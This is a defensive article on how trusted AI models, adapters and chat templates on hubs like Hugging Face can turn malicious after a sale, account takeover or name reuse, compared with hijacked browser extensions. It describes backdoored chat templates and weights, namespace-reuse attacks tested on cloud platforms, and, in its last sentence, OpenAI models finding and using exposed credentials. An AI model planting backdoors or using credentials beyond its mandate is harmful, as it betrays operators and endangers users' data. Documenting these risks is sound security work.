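# Defending against trusted AI models and adapters that turn malicious after a sale or an update

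## What a model repository contains and how it can change

Many companies, universities and public bodies build software on AI models that other people have trained and published on a model hub, a public site for sharing and downloading models. The largest is Hugging Face, which the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the announcement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), reports that the hub has more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that over 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models in January at about 2.1 million, and notes that people add thousands more every day and that nobody could check them all by hand.

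A model that was safe when a team chose it can become dangerous later. Its publisher can upload new files at any time or hand the model to someone else, and a thief can take over the publisher's account. Browser extensions have a long history of such changes, in which developers sold popular extensions and some buyers turned them against the people who had installed them. Models reach users in a similar way, through a public site and under a familiar name.

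### The files

A model repository is the folder on a hub that holds one model. It is also a Git repository, so it holds a history of changes along with the current files. Git is the program most software developers use to track versions. An artifact is any file or set of files that a team downloads from the repository and runs.

The weights, which are the numbers that training produced, take up most of the space, often many gigabytes. They determine how the model turns input into output. The numbers themselves can't harm the machine that loads them, but some file formats can make loading them unsafe. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, traditionally saved weights with pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work that found pickle-based models in circulation that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control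 of the machine. The newer safetensors format doesn't run code when a file is opened. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the company's Transformers library uses safetensors files where a repository has them. A defender should ask why if a repository drops its safetensors file and offers only a pickle file.

A configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and the library uses it to choose which kind of model to build. It can also contain file paths, web addresses and the names of other repositories. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, searched 150,000 repositories for such entries using simple rules, which flagged 35,761 for references to other repositories, 13,091 for file paths and 1,324 for web addresses. They then ran a more careful tool on 1,000 of the flagged repositories and checked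 the results by hand. Only two looked dangerous, and both pointed to unknown repositories. Such entries are therefore common and nearly always harmless, but changing a single line can bring in files from a source that the team using the model never checked.

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The model produces its answer as numbers, which the tokenizer turns back into text. Someone who alters the tokenizer can change what the model receives or what the user reads without changing the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tokenizer manipulation among the supply-chain risks, along with tampered weights, malicious adapters and unsafe model code.

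A chat model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, which it continues. The chat template turns the conversation into that sequence and marks who is speaking. The markers differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share a base model but expect different markers and perform far worse with the wrong ones. Publishers therefore ship the right template with the model. The template is a program that runs every time someone sends the model a message. It is written in Jinja, a small programming language with loops and conditions, and Hugging Face's *Template writing* notes that templates for newer models can run past 100 lines. The template is usually stored in the tokenizer's configuration file, though AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* also allows for a separate file.

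An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves, for example by teaching it the tone of a customer-service desk. Most adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA leaves *W* as it is and trains two smaller matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*, usually with a scaling factor on *BA*. Together *A* and *B* hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*, but their product is the same size as *W* and adding it can change every number in *W*. A small download can therefore change a large model's behaviour a great deal. Adapters usually have their own repositories, often under a different owner from the base model's.

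Some repositories also contain remote code, Python files that the loading library runs on the user's machine. Researchers who invent a new kind of layer may include these files because the standard library has no code for that layer, and users would otherwise have to rebuild it themselves. Transformers runs such files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Siddiq and colleagues explain that the library then imports files with certain names, such as those beginning with `modeling_`, and runs them with the same privileges as any other local Python program.

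GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, packs the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template into one binary file instead of keeping them in separate files, so users cannot read the template without first extracting it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. The companies that train models generally do not make these files. Volunteers do much of the converting and republishing, so users often have to trust a second publisher.

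### Three kinds of harm

Code that runs on loading is the most direct danger. It runs before the model has answered any questions, and it can reach anything the loading program can, such as passwords, customer data and other machines on the network. Pickle files and remote code both make this possible. In one scenario described by Siddiq and colleagues, an attacker hijacks a maintainer's account and uploads altered code to a well-known repository, which users still trust because of its download count and any verified badge. The `trust_remote_code` option helps only to the extent that the loading library enforces it, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, has described versions of Transformers that wrote remote Python files to disk before asking for consent.

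Text slipped into the prompt causes harm later, while the model is in use. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to chat templates. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the altered template put a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, before the operator's instructions. Otherwise it produced the same output as the original template. This is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Across eighteen models from seven families, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and in other tests it made models include the attacker's web addresses more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality without the trigger, so an ordinary test before deployment would have found nothing. Hugging Face's automated scans did not catch the altered files either. A filter on users' messages would not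 help, because the template adds its text after the filter runs.

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by altering a small share of its weights after training. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) studied this on 18 models from 14 families, ranging from 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. Some of the altered models produced text in the format of a tool call, which software connected to a model treats as a command, though Tanveer did not establish that any connected software would have carried it out. Adapters make this kind of attack easier. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang name hidden triggers and weakened safety behaviour as typical attacks for someone who can supply an adapter.

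Some of these harms are easier for a reviewer to spot than others. A programmer can read a Python file or a template line by line to judge what it does, but can't do the same with weights. Comparing two versions of the weights shows which numbers changed, but not how the change will affect what the model does.

### From a name to files

Developers request a model by a two-part name, Owner/Model. The owner part, called the namespace, can belong to only one account at a time, either a person's or an organisation's. When a model moves to a new owner, the hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) concludes that a name alone is not enough to trust a model, partly because outsiders could register namespaces that previous owners had given up.

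To fetch a file, the library builds a download address from the owner, the model, a version and the file name. In the example in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the version is `main`, which is the default branch. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, a developer who specifies no version gets the latest files on that branch.

"Latest" can refer to different files over time because of how Git stores history. Each time the owner saves a change, Git records a commit, a snapshot of the whole repository at that moment. A branch is only a label that points to a commit, and Git's documentation calls it a "lightweight movable pointer". When the owner uploads a new file to `main`, the label moves to the new commit. Everyone who requests `main` after that gets the new file, without any change to their own code.

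Owners use tags to mark releases, with names such as `v1.0`, but they can change which commit a tag points to. The Git manual describes a tag as a reference that never moves, which is a convention that an owner can break. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists one function for creating tags and another for deleting them, so an owner can delete `v1.0` and create a new `v1.0` on a different commit. Only the commit itself stays fixed, because its identifier depends on its contents.

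That identifier is a hash, a short value that a program computes from a file's bytes. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing any of them gives a different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The two hashes look unrelated, although the inputs differ by only one letter. Git computes a commit's hash from the snapshot, a few details such as author and date, and the hash of the commit before it. If the owner alters a file, even an old one, Git creates a new commit with a new hash.

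Pinning means requesting one exact commit instead of whatever the repository holds now. In Hugging Face's libraries, a developer does this by setting the `revision` option to the full 40-character commit hash. The download functions do not accept the seven-character short form that programmers often use. Hugging Face recommends pinning as an extra layer of security for models with remote code, since that code may change. Pinning ensures that the developer gets the same version each time, but not that this version is harmless.

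### An invented example: the support assistant

In this invented example, a company sells kitchen appliances online and runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. The assistant uses a base model from a large organisation, published as `ExampleLab/Base-8B`. The base model has an unusual kind of layer, so its repository includes one file of remote code. The company also runs an adapter on top of the base model, `example-volunteer/support-adapter`, which one person made and maintains in the evenings. The server that runs the assistant holds a password for the order database.

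In March the team tests the assistant on several hundred old customer questions. A colleague reads the remote code and finds nothing wrong with it. The team approves the assistant, and the program that goes live loads the base model with this line:

`AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("ExampleLab/Base-8B", trust_remote_code=True)`

A similar line loads the adapter by its name. Neither line specifies a version, so whenever the company adds a server with an empty disk, the library downloads whatever `main` holds that day.

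| Part | Who can change it | What a bad change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote code | Anyone with write access at ExampleLab | Steal the database password as the server starts |
| Chat template and tokenizer | Anyone with write access at ExampleLab | Add hidden instructions to customers' conversations, or alter the text of answers |
| Base weights | Anyone with write access at ExampleLab | Give false refund advice when a trigger phrase appears |
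| Adapter | The volunteer, or anyone who gets into the volunteer's account | The same as a bad change to the base weights |

The volunteer's adapter has as much influence over what customers read as ExampleLab's base model does. An attacker would probably start with the adapter because only a password protects it, while ExampleLab may have a security team and rules about who can publish.

Suppose the volunteer loses interest in June and hands the adapter to a stranger who has offered to maintain it. The stranger uploads a new file on a Wednesday. A server the company started on Monday still runs the old adapter, but one started on Thursday with the same line of code runs the new one. The company's change history has no record of the switch because nobody at the company changed anything, and the tests from March did not cover the new adapter that customers are now using.

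The team approved one version of the repository, which it had tested and read. The team's code identifies the repository only by name, so it also accepts any later version published under that name, even by a new owner.

This way of loading models is common. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) ran an automatic checker over 692 open-source projects that use language models and found calls without a fixed version in 381 of them (55%). Besides calls that load models from hubs, that figure includes calls to commercial services under a general name such as `gpt-4o`, where the provider can switch the model behind the name. The checker also looks at one file at a time, so it can raise a false alarm when a project sets the version in another file, and about 13% of the hand-checked warnings of this type were wrong. Even so, the lack of a fixed version was the most common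 of the nine problems in the study and made up just over half of all the warnings.

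## How popular browser extensions were sold and turned malicious

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser such as Chrome or Edge, for example blocking adverts or taking screenshots. Most people get their extensions from the browser maker's store. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) puts the number in the Chrome Web Store at up to 180,000, with a typical user installing between 8 and 12. When users install an extension, they grant it permissions, such as reading the pages they visit. After that, the browser normally installs new versions automatically. It accepts whatever the owner publishes under the name the user approved, much as the support assistant's code accepts any new version of the volunteer's adapter.

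### The market for extensions

People who buy extensions are paying for the users. Most extensions are free and many are open source, so anyone can copy their code without paying. McConnell (2021), in *Malware in open-source web extensions*, explains that an extension's store account usually belongs to one person, who can sell it even if many people contributed to the extension. Whoever controls that account can send new code to every browser that has the extension.

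Buyers often make unsolicited offers for popular extensions. According to the technology site gHacks, companies contact the creators of such extensions all the time. Labnol's *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision* is an early first-hand account from a developer whose extension for the news reader Feedly had gained more than 30,000 users when a buyer emailed. Google later removed the extension from its store. Developers can also sell extensions together with their existing users on a marketplace called ExtensionHub, according to HEAL Security. Make Tech Easier calls transfers common and says users are not notified of them, so users usually don't learn of a sale.

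A sale is usually harmless. Developers may sell because they are tired of unpaid work, and a new owner may want to maintain the extension or earn money from it openly. gHacks writes that some buyers exploit the extension's users, such as by adding tracking or injecting adverts. Reporters and researchers write about the sales that go wrong, so the cases below can't show what share of all sales are harmful.

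### Particle and The Great Suspender

Particle, formerly called YouTube+, let people change how YouTube looked and behaved in Chrome. Sometime between May and 11 July 2017, a company offered to buy it and let the developer name the price, according to a news report reposted on a security forum as *"Particle" Chrome Extension Sold to New Dev* (2017). Sophos (2017) quotes the developer's 11 July announcement, which confirmed the sale of the Chrome version and mentioned a proposal to run ads on the extension.

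At about the same time, the buyer released an update that requested permission to read and change data on every website and to manage the user's other extensions. A tool for rearranging YouTube needs neither permission. Users noticed at once and complained. The Next Web's *How a popular Chrome extension became adware* (2017) calls the result adware, software that makes money by showing people adverts they did not ask for. The developer warned users but could no longer change the extension.

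The Great Suspender had far more users, about two million. It put inactive browser tabs to sleep to save memory. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, handed it to a new maintainer. McConnell, one of the volunteers who later investigated, recalls that the announcement mentioned a purchase but gave no hint of who the new maintainer was.

Little seemed to happen for several months. In October, the new owner released version 7.1.8 through the Chrome Web Store. The release did not match the project's public source code on GitHub and came without the usual list of changes. It loaded a script from a website whose name imitated Open Web Analytics, a genuine tool for measuring web traffic. CNCF TAG Security's *The Great Suspender*, a case study by a group that advises open-source projects on security, reports that the store page's privacy policy did not mention the new maintainer or the tracking.

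The volunteers never established exactly what the script did. Its server sent a harmless copy to anyone who opened the script's address directly, and could have sent different code to different users. McConnell feared that the script was collecting passwords and login cookies because, shortly before the release, the new owner had made small changes that seemed to justify asking for permission to intercept web requests.

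The owner removed the suspicious code in version 7.1.9 but kept the wider permissions, so a future update could have brought the code back. McConnell believes most users never received 7.1.9, because 7.1.8 appeared to have switched off automatic updates. Google removed the extension from people's browsers on 4 February 2021, four months after the malicious release. McConnell thinks it took so long partly because people who discovered the problem uninstalled the extension or switched to a safe copy, and then stopped following the discussion.

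McConnell also describes the sale of two ad-blocking tools, Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender. Their developer, Hugo Xu, was worn out by constantly keeping up with changes to websites and sold both to an undisclosed group of developers. The buyers immediately began collecting personal data from Nano Defender's 200,000 or more users.

### QuickLens and ShotBird

QuickLens let people select part of their screen and search for it with Google Lens, Google's image search. Its developer published it on 9 October 2025 and put it up for sale on ExtensionHub two days later. The Hacker News, a computer security news site, reports that the Chrome Web Store page showed a new owner from 1 February 2026. The new owner released a malicious update on 17 February. By then QuickLens had about 7,000 users and a Featured badge from Google.

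Image search and screen capture kept working after the update, but in the background the new version stripped security headers from every page the user visited. Websites send these headers to tell the browser, for example, which scripts it may run. The extension also contacted the attacker's server every five minutes for code, which it ran on each page the user opened. "The actual malicious code never appears in the extension's source files," said John Tuckner of Annex Security, a company that studies extensions. Someone reading those files would have found only the means of running outside code.

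Much of that code was designed to steal from users. Underhill (2026), in *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*, lists scripts that targeted cryptocurrency wallets, copied Gmail messages and recorded what people typed into web forms. Other scripts showed a fake Google update that led Windows users to install malware. Khushal, in *A Google Lens extension that was sold gets weaponized overnight*, notes that users saw a single prompt for new permissions and would have noticed nothing else. Google later removed QuickLens from the store and disabled it in browsers where it was installed.

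Annex had noticed in October that QuickLens was listed for sale, according to HEAL Security, so public evidence of a possible sale existed about four months before the attack. But ordinary users would have had no reason to look for a listing, and a listing doesn't show who the buyer will be.

ShotBird, a screenshot tool by the same developer, had only about 800 users. It came out in November 2024 and had a Featured badge by January 2025. In *From a Sophisticated Browser-Extension Supply-Chain Compromise to a VibeCoded Twist*, monxresearch-sec (2026) used archived copies of the store page to date an "apparent" change of owner. The page still gave the original developer's email address on 9 December 2025 but gave a different one by early March 2026.

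The researcher caught ShotBird partly because the attacker had left debugging messages in the code that the extension fetched, and these began to appear in Chrome's developer console on every site. The extension recorded what people typed into forms and showed fake Chrome updates, and at least one Windows computer went on to run the attacker's code. The researcher reported the extension to Google on 7 and 8 March, and its store page became unavailable on 9 March. The servers behind ShotBird and QuickLens were organised in the same way, and the researcher concluded that the same group probably ran both.

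Google had already tried to prevent this kind of attack. Its newer rules for extensions, called Manifest V3, forbid extensions from running code fetched from a server, so that all the code an extension runs is in the package Google reviews. In 2021, McConnell expected the rule to make malware like The Great Suspender's easier to find. But ShotBird ran fetched code even though it was a Manifest V3 extension.

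### The attacker who both bought and built

QuickLens was one of 19 extensions, 18 for Chrome and one for Edge, that the same attacker turned malicious. Zanki (2026) published the security company Socket's findings about them on 27 August 2026 in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*. The attacker had built 14 of them and bought the other five, including QuickLens, as The Hacker News reports in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Found With Wallet-Stealing and Crypto-Draining Code* (2026). All 19 began as working extensions without malware and received a malicious update after they had gained users.

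The extension with the greatest potential reach was one the attacker had bought, a tool for copying text from websites that block copying. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) counts 70,000 installations on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge. Buying the extension gave the attacker users who already trusted it, which took less work than building an audience from nothing. Earlier in the campaign, which began in about February 2024, the attacker had set up fake websites for AI tools, banking services and other products to lead people to its own extensions, according to DomainTools' *Hidden Threats of Dual-Function Malware Found in Chrome Extensions* (2025).

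Both stores have removed the 19 extensions, but TechSpot warns that people who installed them may still need to delete them by hand.

The security company LayerX found the same pattern in another set of extensions. In the store's records, the listed owner changed shortly before each malicious update. The earlier versions contained none of the code that later fetched instructions from a server.

### ShadyPanda and Cyberhaven: no sale

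An extension can turn malicious without being sold. A group that the company Koi Security named ShadyPanda spent seven years putting extensions into the Chrome and Edge stores. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) divides the 4.3 million users between two operations. Five extensions, including a cleaning tool called Clean Master, had 300,000 users in total. Another five, all for Edge and from the same publisher, had about 4 million, of whom 3 million used one called WeTab.

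Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that the five extensions in the smaller operation had worked normally since 2018. An update in mid-2024 made them download and run new code every hour and record the websites people visited. Extensions that stayed clean for years therefore account for about 7% of the 4.3 million infected users. They are still hard to defend against, because the publisher had behaved well for years and the reports describe no new owner who might have aroused suspicion.

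Cyberhaven is a security company whose extension helps businesses stop employees from leaking data. On 24 December 2024, an attacker used a phishing email to get into an employee's Chrome Web Store account, then published a malicious version of the extension. The malicious code was active for just over 25 hours, from 1:32 UTC on 25 December to 2:50 UTC on 26 December, according to *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (Ting, 2024). It could have stolen cookies and login sessions for certain websites from any Chrome-based browser that automatically updated the extension in that time.

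Cyberhaven was one of many victims. The early figure in SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) covered only the extensions then known to be affected. According to Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton later identified more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users in all, that the same campaign may have compromised. Among other changes, Cyberhaven began alerting its security team whenever anyone publishes a new version of its extension. It also planned to host the extension on its own servers, so that its software could check each copy, and to let customers control when updates reach them.

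### Which defences would have helped

In most of these attacks, an extension earns trust by working well, and then someone else gains control of it. The browser installs the new version automatically, while the extension's name and main features stay the same. Someone discovers the problem later, often by luck. But ShadyPanda needed no change of control, Particle's users objected almost at once, and Cyberhaven found its own problem within a day.

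The table covers pinning and three other defences. Hashing would check whether the files match a version that someone approved or that the publisher actually built. An ownership alert would tell users when the listed owner changed. In an update review, someone would examine a new version before installing it.

| Case | Pinning | Hashing | Ownership alert | Update review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | Yes | Only to enforce a pin | Little, as the sale and update came almost together | Yes, from the new permissions |
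| The Great Suspender | Yes | Yes, since the release differed from the public code | Yes, with about four months' notice | Yes, from the script on an outside site |
| QuickLens | Yes | Only to enforce a pin | Yes, with 16 days' notice | Yes, from the new permissions and the removal of security headers |
| ShotBird | Yes | Only to enforce a pin | Probably, though the date of the transfer is uncertain | Yes, from the removal of security headers |
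| Socket's other four bought extensions | Yes | Only to enforce a pin | Probably | Probably |
| Socket's 14 built extensions | Yes, on a clean early version | Only to enforce a pin | No | Probably |
| ShadyPanda's five long-clean extensions | Yes, on a version from before mid-2024 | Only to enforce a pin | No | Yes, from the hourly downloads of code |
| Cyberhaven | Yes | Yes, against the company's own build | No | Yes, from code the company had not written |

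Pinning a version would have helped in every case, but only for people who already had a clean one. It was also hard for ordinary Chrome users. McConnell writes that the only way to stop Chrome from updating The Great Suspender was to install a copy from the source code by hand. Pinned users also can't stay on one version forever, so they eventually have to decide whether a newer one is safe.

Hashing alone can't distinguish a malicious update from an honest one, because both change the hash. It helps most when there is something independent to compare with. Cyberhaven knew which files it had built, so a program that compared them with the copy in the store could have raised an alarm without understanding the malicious code. Users of The Great Suspender could have made a similar check against its public source code, though they would first have had to build a package from it. QuickLens's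 new owner published the malicious version through the proper account, so a matching hash would only have confirmed that users had received what the new owner published.

An ownership alert would have given QuickLens users just over two weeks to remove the extension or look closely at its next update. Most sales are harmless, so the sensible response to such an alert is to check more carefully. Tools that report a new owner now exist for extensions. An ownership alert would not have helped against ShadyPanda, Cyberhaven or the 14 extensions built by the attacker Socket described.

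Reviewing updates would probably have caught the most of these attacks, and researchers have developed ways to find bad updates by comparing an extension's versions. An image-search tool that strips security headers from every website is suspicious enough to reject, even if the reviewer never sees the stolen passwords or the code that stole them. But someone has to review an update before it runs, and browsers installed these updates before anyone did.

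### How far the comparison with models goes

An extension updates itself on millions of computers, while a team usually downloads a model when it sets up or restarts a server. A model already in memory does not change when its owner uploads new files, so a bad update tends to spread more slowly, and the team can check the model before each new deployment. Most teams could also pin a model to one version by adding one setting to the loading code, which is much easier than pinning an extension in Chrome.

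A slower spread also makes it harder to tell who is affected. When the appliance company's servers run two versions of the adapter, a customer might get a strange answer from one server and a normal answer from another. Malicious models are harder to clean up than malicious extensions, too. Google could disable QuickLens in people's browsers, but a hub that deletes a malicious model can't delete the copies that teams have already downloaded, so each team has to find and replace its own.

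The biggest difference is that reviewers can read an extension's code but not a model's weights. In nearly all of these extension cases, a careful comparison of the old and new versions would have turned up something odd. The same kind of check works on a model's remote code and chat templates. The attacker behind QuickLens had to keep the harmful code on a server to hide it from reviewers, but an attacker who builds a backdoor into an adapter can publish the whole adapter and reveal very little.

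Models also lack the permission prompts that alerted Particle's users. Once a team has turned on `trust_remote_code`, the loading library won't show another prompt if the code starts reading passwords, and it shows none for new weights. Users of extensions also noticed unwanted adverts and, in ShotBird's case, stray messages in the console. A backdoor like the one in Fogel and colleagues' chat templates gives no such sign until the trigger appears, so a team might use the model for a long time without seeing anything wrong. That suggests malicious models could take longer to discover than malicious extensions, although the extension cases can't prove it.

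The number of users is a poor guide to how much damage a malicious extension could do, and an even poorer one for a model. ShotBird mostly endangered its 800 users and their employers. If 800 companies used a malicious adapter, each might pass the adapter's answers on to thousands of customers, and any remote code would run on servers that hold those customers' data.

Store badges and download counts can mislead users of both extensions and models. Google had marked QuickLens and ShotBird as "Featured", and Clean Master was both "Featured" and "Verified", according to Koi's text, reposted by nicolaasjan in *4.3 Million Browsers Infected*. *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, notes that Google had previously validated Clean Master as safe. These labels may have been accurate when Google awarded them, but the extensions kept them as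 their code changed. A model's download count is similarly misleading because it includes downloads of earlier, harmless versions. If the stranger who took over the volunteer's adapter uploaded a backdoored version, the adapter would still look just as popular.

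## How a trusted model repository can pass into hostile hands

A team can prepare for a takeover by listing, for each model repository it uses, who could change the contents and what the team would notice if someone did. The work has five steps:

1. Search the team's code for every model name. Saraf and Balassiano, who work at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found names in default settings, example notebooks and documentation as well as in the lines that load models.
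2. Write down who owns each repository and whether the owner is a person or an organisation. For an organisation, ask who has write access.
3. Request each name from the hub and note whether the hub answers directly, forwards the request to another name or reports that nothing is there.
4. Note any middlemen, such as a cloud company's model catalogue or a volunteer who converts models to GGUF, and trace each model back to its original publisher.
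5. For every account on the list, write down what the team would see if that account uploaded a harmful file tomorrow.

According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, only the owner can change a repository that belongs to a personal account. In an organisation, according to a user's forum answer, *How to change your username*, members with the "write" role can create, rename and delete repositories, and those with the "admin" role can also manage the membership. An admin can also transfer a repository from the organisation to their own account.

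Applying step 5 to the appliance company in the earlier example shows that if the volunteer uploaded a harmful adapter tomorrow, the team would probably not notice until customers complained.

### Sale or handover of an account

Hugging Face's settings page does not let one person transfer a repository directly to another, so Hugging Face asks people who want to do this to send an email. The volunteer could also set up an organisation, add the stranger as an admin and move the adapter into it. The adapter would then have a new name, and the hub would redirect requests for the old name to the new one.

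Giving the stranger the account's password would be simpler for the volunteer. The owner's name, the adapter's address and the download count would stay the same, and no public record would show that someone else was in charge. An organisation can change hands with almost as little public trace when an existing admin adds a new one and leaves.

Many handovers are harmless, and some make a name safer. In May 2025 a member of Debian, a volunteer project that makes a version of Linux, noticed an organisation called Debian on Hugging Face and did not know who controlled it. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, reports that Hugging Face transferred the name to the project. Hugging Face then automatically added another user who had registered with a debian.org email address. A team listing an organisation's members should therefore ask whether an email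 address is enough to join and what role new members get.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone buying a popular model repository and then turning it malicious, as happened with QuickLens and other extensions. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. An attacker who can get that many downloads by imitation has little need to buy a repository. But a sale could also have gone unnoticed, because handing over a password leaves little evidence.

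### Deletion and re-registration of a name

According to Saraf and Balassiano, anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account or organisation. They call the attack this makes possible "model namespace reuse".

Suppose ExampleLab closes down and deletes its organisation. Requests for `ExampleLab/Base-8B` now return a 404 (not found) error, so the next server that the appliance company adds fails to start. An attacker then registers the name `ExampleLab` and uploads a harmful model to a new repository called `Base-8B`. The company's code works again, but it now downloads the attacker's model. Because the company has turned on `trust_remote_code`, it also runs any Python files the attacker has included.

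The outage is a warning, but the team could easily miss it. Only a server that tries to download the model during the gap will fail, and the company may not start any servers that week. An engineer who sees the error one day and finds everything working the next may assume the hub had a brief fault.

Hugging Face does not remove inactive accounts or transfer their names, according to a reply on the company's behalf in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*. If the volunteer just stopped logging in, nobody else could register `example-volunteer`, though someone could still steal the password.

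### Transfer with a redirect, then re-registration

A redirect makes the same attack harder to notice. Suppose a larger company, BiggerLab, buys ExampleLab and moves the base model to `BiggerLab/Base-8B`. Hugging Face answers requests for the old name with status code 307, a redirect that the program follows automatically to fetch the files from the new address. The appliance company's servers keep starting normally, so nobody there has a reason to change the name in the code.

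BiggerLab then deletes the old organisation. The redirect still works, but the name `ExampleLab` is now available. If an attacker registers it and creates a new `Base-8B`, the hub serves the attacker's repository, because a real repository takes priority over a redirect. The company never has an outage, because its requests keep succeeding as they go over time to ExampleLab, then BiggerLab and finally the attacker.

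Before an attacker registers an abandoned owner name, the hub's reply shows whether the model is gone or has moved. A 404 means that the model is gone, and if the owner's page is gone too, the name may be open to anyone. A 307 means that the model has moved. This is safe while the old owner's account exists, but if the account is gone, only the redirect connects the old name to the real model. Once an attacker has registered the name, the hub replies normally, and a team can discover the switch only by comparing the repository with its own records.

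GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, has a similar weakness. It redirects requests for a renamed repository to the new name, but GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse the old name, because the redirects would stop working. The exception is "actions", pieces of code that run automatically when developers build and test software. Requests for an action in a renamed repository fail with an error instead of being redirected. This is inconvenient, but it makes developers look up the new name before any code runs.

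Hugging Face's redirects from old model names have not always worked. According to *How to change your username*, someone reported in 2022 that a model's old name still worked in a browser and in Git but failed in the Transformers library. Developers merged a related fix that August. The failure would at least have alerted users who had not heard about a move.

### Unit 42's tests on Google's and Microsoft's clouds

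Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on services that companies use to run models. They began with Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning, whose catalogue lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark means Google has verified that a model can run there. The researchers checked whether the owner of each model in the catalogue still existed on Hugging Face. They found several models whose owners were gone but which Google still listed and marked as verified.

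The researchers registered one of the missing names, created a model under the original model's name and included code that would connect back to their computer. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, the code ran and gave them access to the machine serving it. Their access was limited because Google runs each such model in its own container, a closed-off environment with few permissions. They removed the harmful code after the test.

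The researchers repeated the test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which also offered models from deleted accounts. Their code gained the same permissions as the customer's model-serving machine, which would have given a real attacker a foothold in that customer's Azure account.

The researchers also searched public projects on GitHub for code that loads Hugging Face models, extracted the model names and checked whether their owners still existed. Thousands of projects, some of them well known, used names that an attacker could register. Some of these names still worked through redirects, so the projects ran normally and users saw no sign of a problem. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science, also offered several vulnerable models. A company could therefore receive a hijacked model without contacting Hugging Face.

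Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying them. This greatly shortens the time an attacker has, but it could still miss a name that one person deletes and another registers between scans, unless Google also checks that the owner hasn't changed.

Hugging Face does not appear to have announced any change to its rule on reusing names since the research came out in September 2025. The user who wrote the long answer in *How to change your username* searched the public documentation in July 2026 and found nothing on whether an organisation's old name stays reserved after a rename. The company may have tightened the rule without saying so, but a team should assume that deleted names can still be reused.

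A related problem persisted into 2026 in Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people host small web applications. A Space's web address joins the owner's name and the Space's name with a hyphen, so two owners can end up with the same address. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) describes how an attacker could wait for someone to delete a Space and then take over its address. Any website that had embedded the old Space would then show the attacker's Space, still under a Hugging Face address.

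### Stolen access tokens

An access token is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. A publisher might store one in an automated system that uploads new versions of a model. Anyone who copies a token with write permission can upload files that the hub will treat as the publisher's own. The owner has not changed, so an ownership alert would not help, just as it did not help against the attack on Cyberhaven's extension.

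Tokens can leak when someone breaks into a service that stores them. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* covers an earlier break-in at Spaces. Hugging Face suspected that an intruder had seen some of the secrets users kept there. The company cancelled some tokens and encouraged users to switch to fine-grained ones, which a publisher can limit to particular repositories and actions.

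People also leave credentials in public by mistake, and AI agents can now find them. OpenAI (2026) reports that while its models were breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, they found and used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services.

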